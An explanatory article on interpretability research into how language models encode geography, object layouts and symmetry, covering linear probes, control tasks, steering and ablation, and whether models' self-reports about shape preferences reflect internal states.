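# How transformer language models represent space and symmetry, and whether their stated preferences about shapes reflect those representations

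## What it means for a model to represent a concept

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, much of which describes spatial facts, such as which city lies north of another, where a character left the keys, or what a square looks like after a quarter turn. Researchers can recover some of this spatial information from the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. The same models will often answer when asked which of two shapes they prefer. The answer might come from an internal representation of the shapes or, equally, from what people tend to write about shapes. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a careful definition of "represent".

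In machine learning, any internal state of a network counts as a representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* contrasts this usage with a stricter one from cognitive science, in which a pattern of internal activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar case with a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses the information it carries about the streets, while someone who only soaks up spilled milk with it does not. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but the walker doesn't use that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink.

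Saying that a language model represents a concept can mean any of three claims, each stronger than the last. Information is *decodable* if an observer can compute it from the model's internal numbers. The model *uses* the information if altering it inside the model changes the output in the expected way. The model can *report* the information if its statements about its internal state are accurate because that state caused them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

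### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, that it learned in training. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers.

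Each layer of a transformer, the design behind modern language models, has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: the list for "bat" may start out with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The other part, a small neural network called an MLP, then transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their output to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. For the fifth layer, for instance:

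activation after layer 5 = activation after layer 4 + attention output + MLP output

The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information, so a late layer can read what an early one wrote. After the last layer, a linear formula turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

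Pythia-160M, a small research model, has 12 layers, and its activations are lists of 768 numbers. Researchers describe activations geometrically because each list is also a point in a 768-dimensional space. According to the influential linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept, and how far the activation already extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts fit a curve better than a single direction. For example, months and weekdays lie on circles.

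### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for latitude, a researcher runs the model on a list of city names and records the activation at the last token of each name, at one layer. She sets some cities aside and uses the rest to find the formula's weights that best predict latitude, without changing the model. Then she applies the same formula to the cities she set aside.

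If activations had only two numbers, *a* and *b*, the whole procedure would fit in a small table. The latitudes below are real, in rounded degrees, but the activations are invented.

| City | Group | Activation (*a*, *b*) | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | fitting | (3.0, 1.0) | 60 | 60 |
| Paris | fitting | (2.2, 0.5) | 49 | 49 |
| Cairo | fitting | (2.0, 2.0) | 30 | 30 |
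| Nairobi | fitting | (0.2, 1.5) | −1 | −1 |
| Rome | held out | (2.3, 1.2) | 42 | 44 |
| Athens | held out | (1.9, 1.4) | 38 | 34 |
| Caracas | held out | (0.8, 1.2) | 10 | 14 |

The best formula for the four fitting cities is latitude = 20*a* − 10*b* + 10. It fits them perfectly, but that proves little because four cities are easy to fit with three adjustable numbers. A linear formula with 768 weights can usually fit any values for a few hundred cities. The probe therefore has to be tested on the held-out cities, where its predictions are off by 2, 4 and 4 degrees.

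The usual score, R², compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. The average latitude of the held-out cities is 30, and guessing it every time gives squared errors that add up to 12² + 8² + 20² = 608. The probe's add up to 2² + 4² + 4² = 36, so R² is 1 − 36/608, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

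To check whether the score depends on latitude at all, we can fit a control probe to shuffled labels, with Oslo at −1, Paris at 30, Cairo at 60 and Nairobi at 49, and test it against the true latitudes of the held-out cities. R² drops to about −1.3. The activations and the fitting procedure have not changed, so the earlier score must have come from the match between activations and latitudes. Chance can raise or lower the score from a single shuffle, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome? (2021)*, an early study of geographic probes, averages over ten shuffles.

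### Why linear

A probe could be any formula, including a large neural network, but a large network might compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, add a theoretical objection to large probes. Two models that give identical scores for every input can still have different final activations, because the last step is linear and its weights can undo a rotation or a stretch. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard technical assumptions, these activations differ only by an affine map, which is an invertible linear transformation plus a shift.

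A claim about what a model represents should not depend on which of these interchangeable coordinate systems training produced. So for every probe that works in one system, a good family of probes should include one that gives the same readings in the other. Linear formulas meet this requirement, because putting an affine map inside a linear formula yields another linear formula. A family restricted to ten of the individual numbers does not, because a rotation spreads those ten across all the others. If the family must also have a limited number of adjustable weights, the only options are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case.

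The proof applies only to the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that the relevant symmetries need not be exactly affine deeper inside a network, so for middle layers the argument is a motivation rather than a proof.

Their experiments also show that a linear probe can miss information present in the activations. They hid two values, each +1 or −1, in artificial activations and tested whether probes could tell if the values were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1%, which is chance. A quadratic probe scored 100%, because it can multiply the values together and check the sign. Mirror symmetry is also a match between two things, the halves of a figure, so a linear probe for symmetry could fail even if both halves were readable from the activations, unless an earlier layer had already compared them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Yetman also argues this,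 comparing the situation to a scavenger hunt with clues that a child cannot follow but an adult might.

### How a good score can mislead

A probe may learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word an arbitrary tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the arbitrary tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The neural network's high score on parts of speech is therefore rather weak evidence about ELMo, and even the linear probe memorised a fair amount.

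The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on arbitrary ones was wider on the second layer. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that a score depends on the probe and its data set as well as on the model.

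Correlated properties are harder to catch, because a probe that picks them up can still pass a held-out test. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two probes. The first outputs T, which is 1 when the property of interest is present and 0 otherwise. The second outputs T + ½N, where N is defined the same way for a correlated property. The second probe gives every positive item a score of at least 1 and every negative item at most ½. Both probes therefore separate the items perfectly, but the second probe's output also changes when only N changes.

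Klein found the same thing in real models. He fitted probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes with equivalent accuracy on one model, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the "service" score by between 54% and 83% of the distance from bad service to good. When opinions of food and service were uncorrelated in the fitting data, the shift among the best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. The remedy is to choose items in which the property varies independently of others likely to accompany it, and then to edit one property at a time. Symmetrical shapes, for example, tend to have familiar names and short descriptions.

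Surface text can also correlate with a concept. For example, the spelling of a city's name gives some clue to its latitude, even without a language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) controls for this with a probe that receives only short strings of characters from the input. If that probe does as well as the one fitted to activations, the activations have not improved the prediction.

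Yetman is less troubled by correlations than Klein. He discusses probes that separated true from false statements using a LLaMA model's activations but failed on negated versions of the same statements, with some probes scoring below chance. The probes had evidently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original set. Yetman replies that this was still information about truth, though indirect, and that brains work this way too, since cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina and only through them to objects. This seems to justify the word "information", but it does not support the claim that the model represents truth in particular, and the same caution applies to symmetry.

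### From decodable to used

To show that a model uses information, a researcher has to change that information and observe the output. Researchers commonly do this in three ways.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to an activation. In the invented example, the probe's weights give the direction (20, −10). Adding a tenth of it to the activation for Caracas moves (0.8, 1.2) to (2.8, 0.2), which raises the probe's estimate to latitude 64, north of Oslo. If the model's answers then place Caracas north of Rome, latitude along this direction influences them. If they still place Caracas in the tropics, they did not depend on what the probe measured.

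*Ablation* removes information. The simplest version subtracts whatever part of an activation *h* lies along the probe's direction *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

After this, the probe returns 10 for every city. *Patching* copies all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another, for instance from a sentence about Oslo into the same sentence about Caracas.

Barez and colleagues describe a case where steering works very well. Researchers subtracted the average activation on requests a model accepts from the average on requests it refuses, and moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another, and that an intervention may alter several features at once or work through an unintended route. A successful steering experiment is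 therefore evidence that a direction affects the model's behavior, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

Ablation can also mislead, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains with a two-number example. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe can read *y* just as accurately from the second copy. If later layers relied on the first copy, the model's answers get much worse even though the information is still there. If they relied on the second, the answers don't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use *y*.

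Jiang tested models that track a running quantity, such as the depth of nested brackets, and found that probe accuracy recovered in every case when new probes were trained after such deletions. A better procedure deletes directions one at a time until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. By that measure, two pretrained models relied heavily on the information. Removing it reduced their accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%.

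Models often don't use information that a probe can decode. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read which category a concept belonged to in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the corresponding directions had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

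Information can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that showed objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the same parts, but patching them had no effect on the answer.

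Even when a probe's direction influences the model, the probe's accuracy can come largely from information the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into many features and identified which ones a truth probe relied on. They then deleted small groups of features while the model judged statements true or false. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of judgements. Deleting an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. They checked throughout that the model still answered "True" or "False", since an intervention that breaks the model would also change its answers.

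### What a report would require

A system can represent something without being able to say so. Yetman notes that the standard examples of representation in cognitive science are mental maps and feature detectors that work below awareness. A model's failure to report an internal state is therefore not evidence that the state is absent, and even a fluent report is only weak evidence that it exists.

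A model can make statements about the world and statements about itself. "Rome lies north of Caracas" is about the world, and an internal representation of latitude may well have produced it. "I chose the hexagon because it is symmetrical" is about what caused the model's choice. People often write sentences like this, so a model trained on their writing could produce one whatever had caused its choice, and the explanation could still be true by luck.

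Evidence that a model's report genuinely reflects an internal state has to show that the report depends on that state. A researcher would change the state inside the model, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the report changes to match. The report should not change when she alters something unrelated. Tests of introspection in language models roughly follow this plan.

### Four senses of "symmetry"

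In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. For example, a square turned by 90 degrees about its centre lands on itself. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that does nothing, and four reflections. The definition also covers things that are not shapes, which causes problems when the word is used in research on language models.

*Symmetry of a figure* is the familiar sense of symmetry. The square with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) is symmetric because it can be rotated or reflected onto itself. If the third corner is moved to (3, 2), no rotation or reflection does this except the trivial one that leaves every point in place. A model that represents this property must have an internal difference between the two figures that corresponds to their symmetry, not just to their coordinates or names.

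A body of text has *statistical symmetry* when relabelling certain words leaves its co-occurrence statistics unchanged. For example, suppose that how often two weekdays appear near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on the number of days between them. Monday and Tuesday would then co-occur as often as Thursday and Friday, and moving every weekday on by one day, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and Sunday becomes Monday, would not change the statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found a close approximation to this pattern for the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

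Activations can also form *a regular shape*. If the activations for the seven weekdays lie at equal distances around a circle, they form a regular heptagon, which has rotational and reflection symmetries. Karkada and colleagues argue that symmetrical word statistics produce such circles. Symmetry in the statistics is still distinct from symmetry in the activations, because the statistics are a property of the text, and there is no reason to expect an untrained model's weekday activations to form a circle, however regular the text is.

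Finally, symmetry can be *a topic*. A model may have a direction that becomes active whenever a passage is about symmetry, whether in snowflakes, Baroque façades or particle physics.

A model could have any of these without the others. A model that arranges the weekdays in a perfect circle has a convenient layout for computing which day comes three days after Friday, but that circle doesn't help it determine whether a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Another model might represent the square's symmetry as a single number, high for the square and low for the figure with the displaced corner, which requires only a line and no circle. A third model might even place its activations for "top left", "top right", "bottom right" and "bottom left" at the corners of a square, yet be unable to distinguish a symmetrical figure from a lopsided one.

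Representing symmetry as a topic is the sense most easily mistaken for representing the symmetry of a figure. A probe fitted to sentences such as "a square is symmetrical" and "a scalene triangle is not" could score well by detecting the shapes' names or the way people write about symmetry. A fairer test would give the model lists of coordinates or grids of characters, without naming the figure or using the word "symmetrical".

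## Positions of real places

The latitude probe described above is a small version of an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they tried to extract a map of the world from a language model's activations, and much later work reuses their data. Their models are now several generations old, so their results are best read as history, as are those of a second 2023 study that tried to move places on the map. The objections to these results, however, apply equally to newer models.

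### Reading coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The places included cities, lakes, bridges and schools. They fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude at every layer of three open Llama-2 models from Meta (with 7, 13 and 70 billion adjustable weights) and six Pythia models. The table gives the linear probes' R² on held-out places for Llama-2, with the R² of a small neural network probe in brackets.

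| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 (0.90) | 0.80 (0.82) | 0.22 (0.20) |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.90 (0.92) | 0.83 (0.82) | 0.24 (0.23) |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.91 (0.93) | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.36 (0.31) |

Scores rose steadily over the first half of a model's layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. The neural network probe scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear one on the world and US data and lower on the New York data, so the linear probe recovers nearly everything the more flexible one does. Adding a question about the place's coordinates to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

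About a quarter of the world entries have names that include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and so indicate where the place is.

### Countries or coordinates?

A probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no internal map. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no feature for each country and no information about where any country is. A probe could give the feature for France a weight of 46 and the one for Norway a weight of 61, and it would predict latitude quite well. It would have learned those latitudes from its training labels rather than from the model.

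Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem too. They fitted probes to data that left out one country, US state or New York borough, then tested them on places in the omitted area. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Lower is better on this measure, and random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the area raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries, from 0.12 to 0.19 for US states and from 0.26 to 0.43 for New York boroughs. The world and US results were still much better than chance, but the New York result was only slightly better.

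The probes tended to predict the correct relative position for a country left out of their training data, but not its correct absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across national borders could produce the same pattern.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the same world data more strictly. Guessing the average coordinates of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.88 from Llama-2-7B's activations. R² on this data therefore mostly measures whether the probe gets the country right. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true position was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the probe did worse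 than guessing the average, with R² values of −0.22 and −0.64.

A model with an accurate layout could still fail the continent test, though. If places lie on a curved surface in the activations, a linear formula fitted to four continents could be badly wrong on the fifth. Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that the activations encode location in more detail than country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that linearly predicted a place's country, and a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The ordinary probe probably misses much of this within-country order because differences between countries dominate the fit.

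### The objection from word associations

Writers tend to mention nearby places together and to describe them with the same words for languages, currencies, food and weather. A model that learns these associations gives neighbouring places similar activations, and a probe can turn the similarities into coordinates. The associations may well be enough to explain why probes can recover coordinates, since Karkada and colleagues derive decodable coordinates from word statistics alone.

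Barenholtz tested how well word associations alone predict a place's location by replacing the model with static word vectors. A static vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words a given word appears near, and it is the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The model's predictions were much more precise, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

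Some of the associations are easy to recognise. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", though none of these words is a coordinate.

Barenholtz acknowledges that this doesn't show language models lack a map. A map has to come from some kind of evidence, and a model could build one from co-occurrence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a more serious worry, which is that a model's internal states might match the statistics of language, which in turn match the world. If the model's success depends only on the match with language, its match with the world is a side effect. Probe scores can't settle which match the model's success depends on, so answering this worry requires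 experiments that change the representation.

### Trying to move a city

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual MLP neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found several that tracked location fairly well by themselves. They then set two of these to zero in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's next-token predictions worsened most. These were mainly descriptions of climate for one neuron, while in many of the passages for the other, the next word was "Europe", and in the worst case its probability fell about sevenfold.

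They took the existence of such neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. That seems too strong a conclusion if the features are supposed to form a map. The lists show only the ten worst passages for each neuron, and a neuron that represents "somewhere in Europe" would produce the same result as one that encodes longitude. They also set one neuron to a range of values and saw the model's answer change, but it was a time neuron, and the answers were decades of publication.

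Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested position directly in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. In these models, unlike in Llama-2, neural network probes clearly outperformed linear ones. They edited a city's position in small steps, each time using the probe's formula to work out whether to raise or lower each number in the activation to move the predicted location towards a chosen point.

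In their first test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Editing earlier activations towards the city's true location improved the classifier's accuracy, editing them away reduced it, and adding random noise had no effect. Editing Tokyo's activations towards the location of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

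The second test checked whether the model's own next word was the right country after a prompt saying that a city "is located in the country of". Moving the city's activation towards its true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away cut accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. The model had been naming the wrong country about half the time, so it had plenty of room to improve, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it was already close to its best and that extra spatial information couldn't help much.

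The collapse is also hard to interpret. Changing an activation enough in a harmful direction can break a model's answer for reasons unrelated to geography, and Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a random edit of the same size for this test.

These experiments only partly answer the objection from word associations. Editing the information that the probes read shifts the model's answers in a geographically sensible direction, so the model probably uses that information. But the experiments don't show that the information takes the form of coordinates. All of the answers were countries, and an edit that moves Tokyo towards Buenos Aires may just add "South American" and remove "East Asian". A better test would move a city within its own country and check whether the model's answers about distances changed to match.

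### Places the model has not memorised

A model that has a map should be able to give sensible descriptions of locations between the places it knows. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* with three newer open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They fine-tuned the models to describe a given location, using about 450,000 short location descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "five-minute walk from the beach". They divided each city into a grid and withheld a fifth of the cells from training.

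Some versions of each model received the location as text, for example "(34.062403, -118.372775)". Others received a list of 144 numbers that changes smoothly from place to place. The scores below, averaged over the three models, measure how similar in meaning the generated descriptions were to the real ones in Los Angeles.

| How the model received the location | Locations seen in tuning | Withheld cells |
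|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | 0.559 | 0.537 |
| Smooth encoding | 0.554 | 0.547 |

Copying descriptions from the four nearest known locations scored 0.521 in the withheld cells, so the tuned models did more than repeat nearby ones. The smooth encoding also lost less of its score outside the known areas. However, the differences are small, and the withheld cells were only about half a kilometre across in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre in London.

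Chu and colleagues also probed five layers of each model for the coordinates matching a description. The error was usually lowest near the last layer, whereas the Llama-2 scores had levelled off halfway through the layers. The prompt may explain the difference, because it asked for the coordinates and the researchers recorded the activation just before the model would give them. The result is more useful for comparing layers than for judging how precisely the probes locate places. The probes were neural networks, and the researchers split the tuning data at random, so phrases from the same listing could appear in both the probes' training and test sets.

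These experiments gave the models a location and asked for a description, so they don't test whether a model can locate an unfamiliar place from its name. The closest they came to a map question was a small demonstration in which versions of Gemma estimated the distance to Los Angeles airport from seven withheld locations. With the smooth encoding, the estimates tended to rise with the true distance, from 2.5 miles for a location 1.3 miles away to 24 miles for one 21.3 miles away, and were off by 5.6 miles on average. A version given only the grid cell number always answered between 10.5 and 14 miles, and was off by 4.7 miles on average. The model with the smooth encoding had evidently learned something about distance, but seven locations are too few to say how much.

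### What a map requires beyond coordinates

An *internal map*, following Williams's account, is a set of internal states whose relations match the relations between places, where the system's success at some task depends on that match. For geography, the most important relations are distances, directions and routes. An internal map is therefore more than a set of decodable coordinates. A spreadsheet of latitudes and longitudes determines the distance and direction between any two cities, but these still have to be calculated, and the spreadsheet doesn't include the roads between them.

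The evidence on *distances* is mixed. Chen and colleagues checked whether countries that are close on the globe are also close in the models' activations. The average rank correlation was about 0.2, which means that, of two countries, the one nearer to a third on the globe was also nearer in the activations roughly 60% of the time. A 2025 study, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared the distances between city activations with those on several candidate shapes, including a flat plane, a cylinder and a sphere. The sphere fitted best in every model tested, but that doesn't show how well it fitted or whether the models use it. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) also reports a sphere for the positions of stars.

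Some causal evidence suggests that models process stated distances. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B unfinished sentences placing a British town some number of miles "from the city of", and patched in activations from a sentence that said "near" (*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, 2026). The model's predictions moved towards those for "near", most strongly when the stated distance was in the hundreds of miles. The researchers call the results preliminary. They measured how much the predictions changed but did not check whether the cities the model named were the right distance away.

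The main evidence about directions in general language models is that the 2023 probes got the relative position of missing countries roughly right, which shows that some directional information can be decoded. Models' behaviour was less impressive, at least until recently. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) cites a benchmark of 700 map questions on which none of 30 models scored above 67%. Distance, direction and route planning were among the weak points. Those scores are out of date as a measure of ability and are poor evidence about models' internal representations.

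In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers only on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The best model made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its rides was tangled, and the model did worse when forced to take detours. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside that model. They could decode nearly all of the 4,516 intersections. They also edited the model's internal representation of the taxi's position, placing it at an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections tested, the model's next move was to the destination in at least one test scene. To test the streets, they inserted an intersection, fed in a turn and checked which intersection became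 more active. It was the correct one for 77% of streets.

The model also had a separate internal representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the taxi kept making legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to overlap between the activations for different intersections. On long or unusual rides, the signal for the taxi's position got weaker, and the model sometimes acted as if the taxi were somewhere else, even though its map was accurate.

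This is the most complete case for an internal map, but the model was trained only on routes and could hardly predict the next turn without tracking its position. A general language model can predict most sentences about Paris without representing which streets meet at the Bastille. Ordinary writing describes only a few places at a time, and *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) examines whether a model can assemble a map from such partial descriptions.

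## Positions of objects and characters within a text

A model may know where Paris is from thousands of training documents, but it can learn that a cup is to the left of a lamp only from the prompt. Researchers can invent such scenes, which rules out memorised answers. However, the prompt often states the answer, so a probe may detect the wording of the relation rather than an internal representation of the layout.

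### Objects in a described scene

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) defines a *spatial world model* as a three-dimensional space, a set of objects and a position for each object. The model is *linear* if directions in the activations serve as the axes of that space. Two testable properties follow. First, opposite relations should have opposite directions (right = −left), and independent relations, such as left and above, should have perpendicular directions. Second, the direction for "above and left" should be the sum of the directions for "above" and "left".

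One study generated sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations, and recorded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the last token before the full stop. Linear probes identified the relation with 100% accuracy at all three layers tested, even for objects left out of the probes' training data. However, every sentence includes the words for the relation, so a probe that only detected words such as "above" would score just as well.

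The test of geometric consistency is more informative. Tehenan and colleagues measured angles in the full activations and again after principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which a set of points varies most. The table shows how many degrees each result at layer 24 was from the ideal.

| Property | Full activations | Reduced space |
|---|---|---|
| Above is the opposite of below | 63° | 12° |
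| Left is the opposite of right | 15° | 5° |
| In front is the opposite of behind | 84° | 6° |
| Relations add up, four diagonals in a plane (average) | 67° | 6° |
| Relations add up, twelve diagonals in three dimensions (average) | 70° | 20° |

The relations therefore fit together well only in the reduced space. Discarding the other dimensions is reasonable if they contain unrelated information, but it also makes chance agreement more likely. Two random directions in a plane lie within 6° of each other one time in 30, whereas in thousands of dimensions this practically never happens. Still, four good matches out of four are unlikely to be due to chance.

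The sums may have a simpler explanation, though. A phrase like "above and left" contains both words, so its average activation might resemble the sum of each word's average even in a model that doesn't represent space. This doesn't explain the opposites, although non-spatial pairs such as hot and cold might show the same pattern.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the final token's activation and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for above, below and left, in 79 for right, in 62 for in front and in only 5 for behind. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

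A trial counted as a success if the answer contained the right word, so a vector that only made the word "left" more likely would pass. A test of the layout would use the vector to move the cup to the left of the table, then ask where the table is relative to the cup. The model should answer "right", even though the edit was towards "left".

### Distance and angle as a code for relations

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, took more care to separate relations from wording. They described small layouts of objects on a grid, putting the sentences in random order and stating each relation in a random direction ("the ball is left of the plane" or "the plane is right of the ball"). After the description, they listed all the objects again in a fixed order and probed the activations at these names. The probe therefore could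 not use the distance between two names in the description to predict the distance between the objects in the scene.

Their *polar probe* tests whether distance in the activations encodes which objects are related and direction encodes how. For two objects with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, it computes

δ = *B*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

where *B* is a matrix fitted to the data. The length of δ predicts how many steps apart the objects are. The angle between δ and a fitted direction for each relation predicts which relation holds between them.

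Suppose the ball is left of the plane and below the shirt. A perfect probe could place the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). Subtracting the ball's position from each of the others gives one step right for the plane and one step up for the shirt. The plane and the shirt are two steps apart on the grid but only 1.41 apart in a straight line. This doesn't lower the probe's score, which depends only on ranking the distances correctly.

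In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between the structure predicted by probes and the true structure reached about 0.8 for distance and 0.5 to 0.7 for the type of relation. These ranges cover layouts and four other kinds of structure: family trees, metro maps, the order of numerical variables, and who helps or follows whom. The test structures were new to the probes, and the same probes scored near zero on a model with random weights. Scores fell as the researchers added entities, and fell substantially when they changed the entities' names.

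The success on family trees and on who helps whom shows that a geometric code need not represent space. Models might use distance and direction to track relations in general. The five kinds of structure mostly occupied separate parts of the activations, but the parts for layouts and for the order of numerical variables clearly overlapped. Left and right may therefore share some of their representation with less and greater.

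Diego-Simón and colleagues also compared the probe's errors with the model's answers to questions about each structure. The model tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe's error in direction was larger, but errors in distance showed no such link. Adding a relation's direction to the activation of the correct object raised the probability of the correct answer in the middle layers, and subtracting it lowered the probability. General damage to the activations is unlikely to explain these opposite effects, so the model probably uses the directions. The evidence for distance shows only that it can be decoded. The researchers did not test whether moving an object to a new position would produce the matching new answer.

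### A grid world in six formats

A prompt can describe a scene in prose, give coordinates or draw the scene in characters. If a model converted all of these into one internal layout, a probe fitted to one format should work on the others. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested this with a game in which the model moves an agent towards a goal on a five-by-five grid, one step at a time. The study used six formats that gave the same information. Two used coordinates (in JSON, a common data format, or in chess notation), two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two described it in prose by row or by column.

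Performance depended heavily on the format. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON coordinates, but only 30% with the best format that did not use coordinates. A 90-billion-parameter model reached it in 98% of trials with JSON. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Martorell fitted linear probes to the 8-billion-weight model to predict whether each of the 25 cells held the agent and whether it held the goal. On held-out states, the probes outperformed probes fitted to shuffled labels at every layer and in every format. This is unsurprising, because the activations were averaged over the whole prompt, which stated both positions.

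The probes barely transferred between formats. Even in the last layer, where transfer was best, a probe fitted to one format did not significantly beat the shuffled baseline on any other. This is evidence against a common layout, but it is not conclusive, because a change of format may shift every activation by the same amount. That would make the probe's predictions inaccurate without changing the layout.

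Martorell then looked for units (individual numbers in the activations) that behaved alike in all six formats. No unit tracked a particular cell, but 448 correlated with the agent's horizontal coordinate, 258 with its vertical coordinate and 373 with whether it stood at the edge of the grid. Another 286 correlated with whether the chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal, and these were also somewhat more active on unrelated questions about space.

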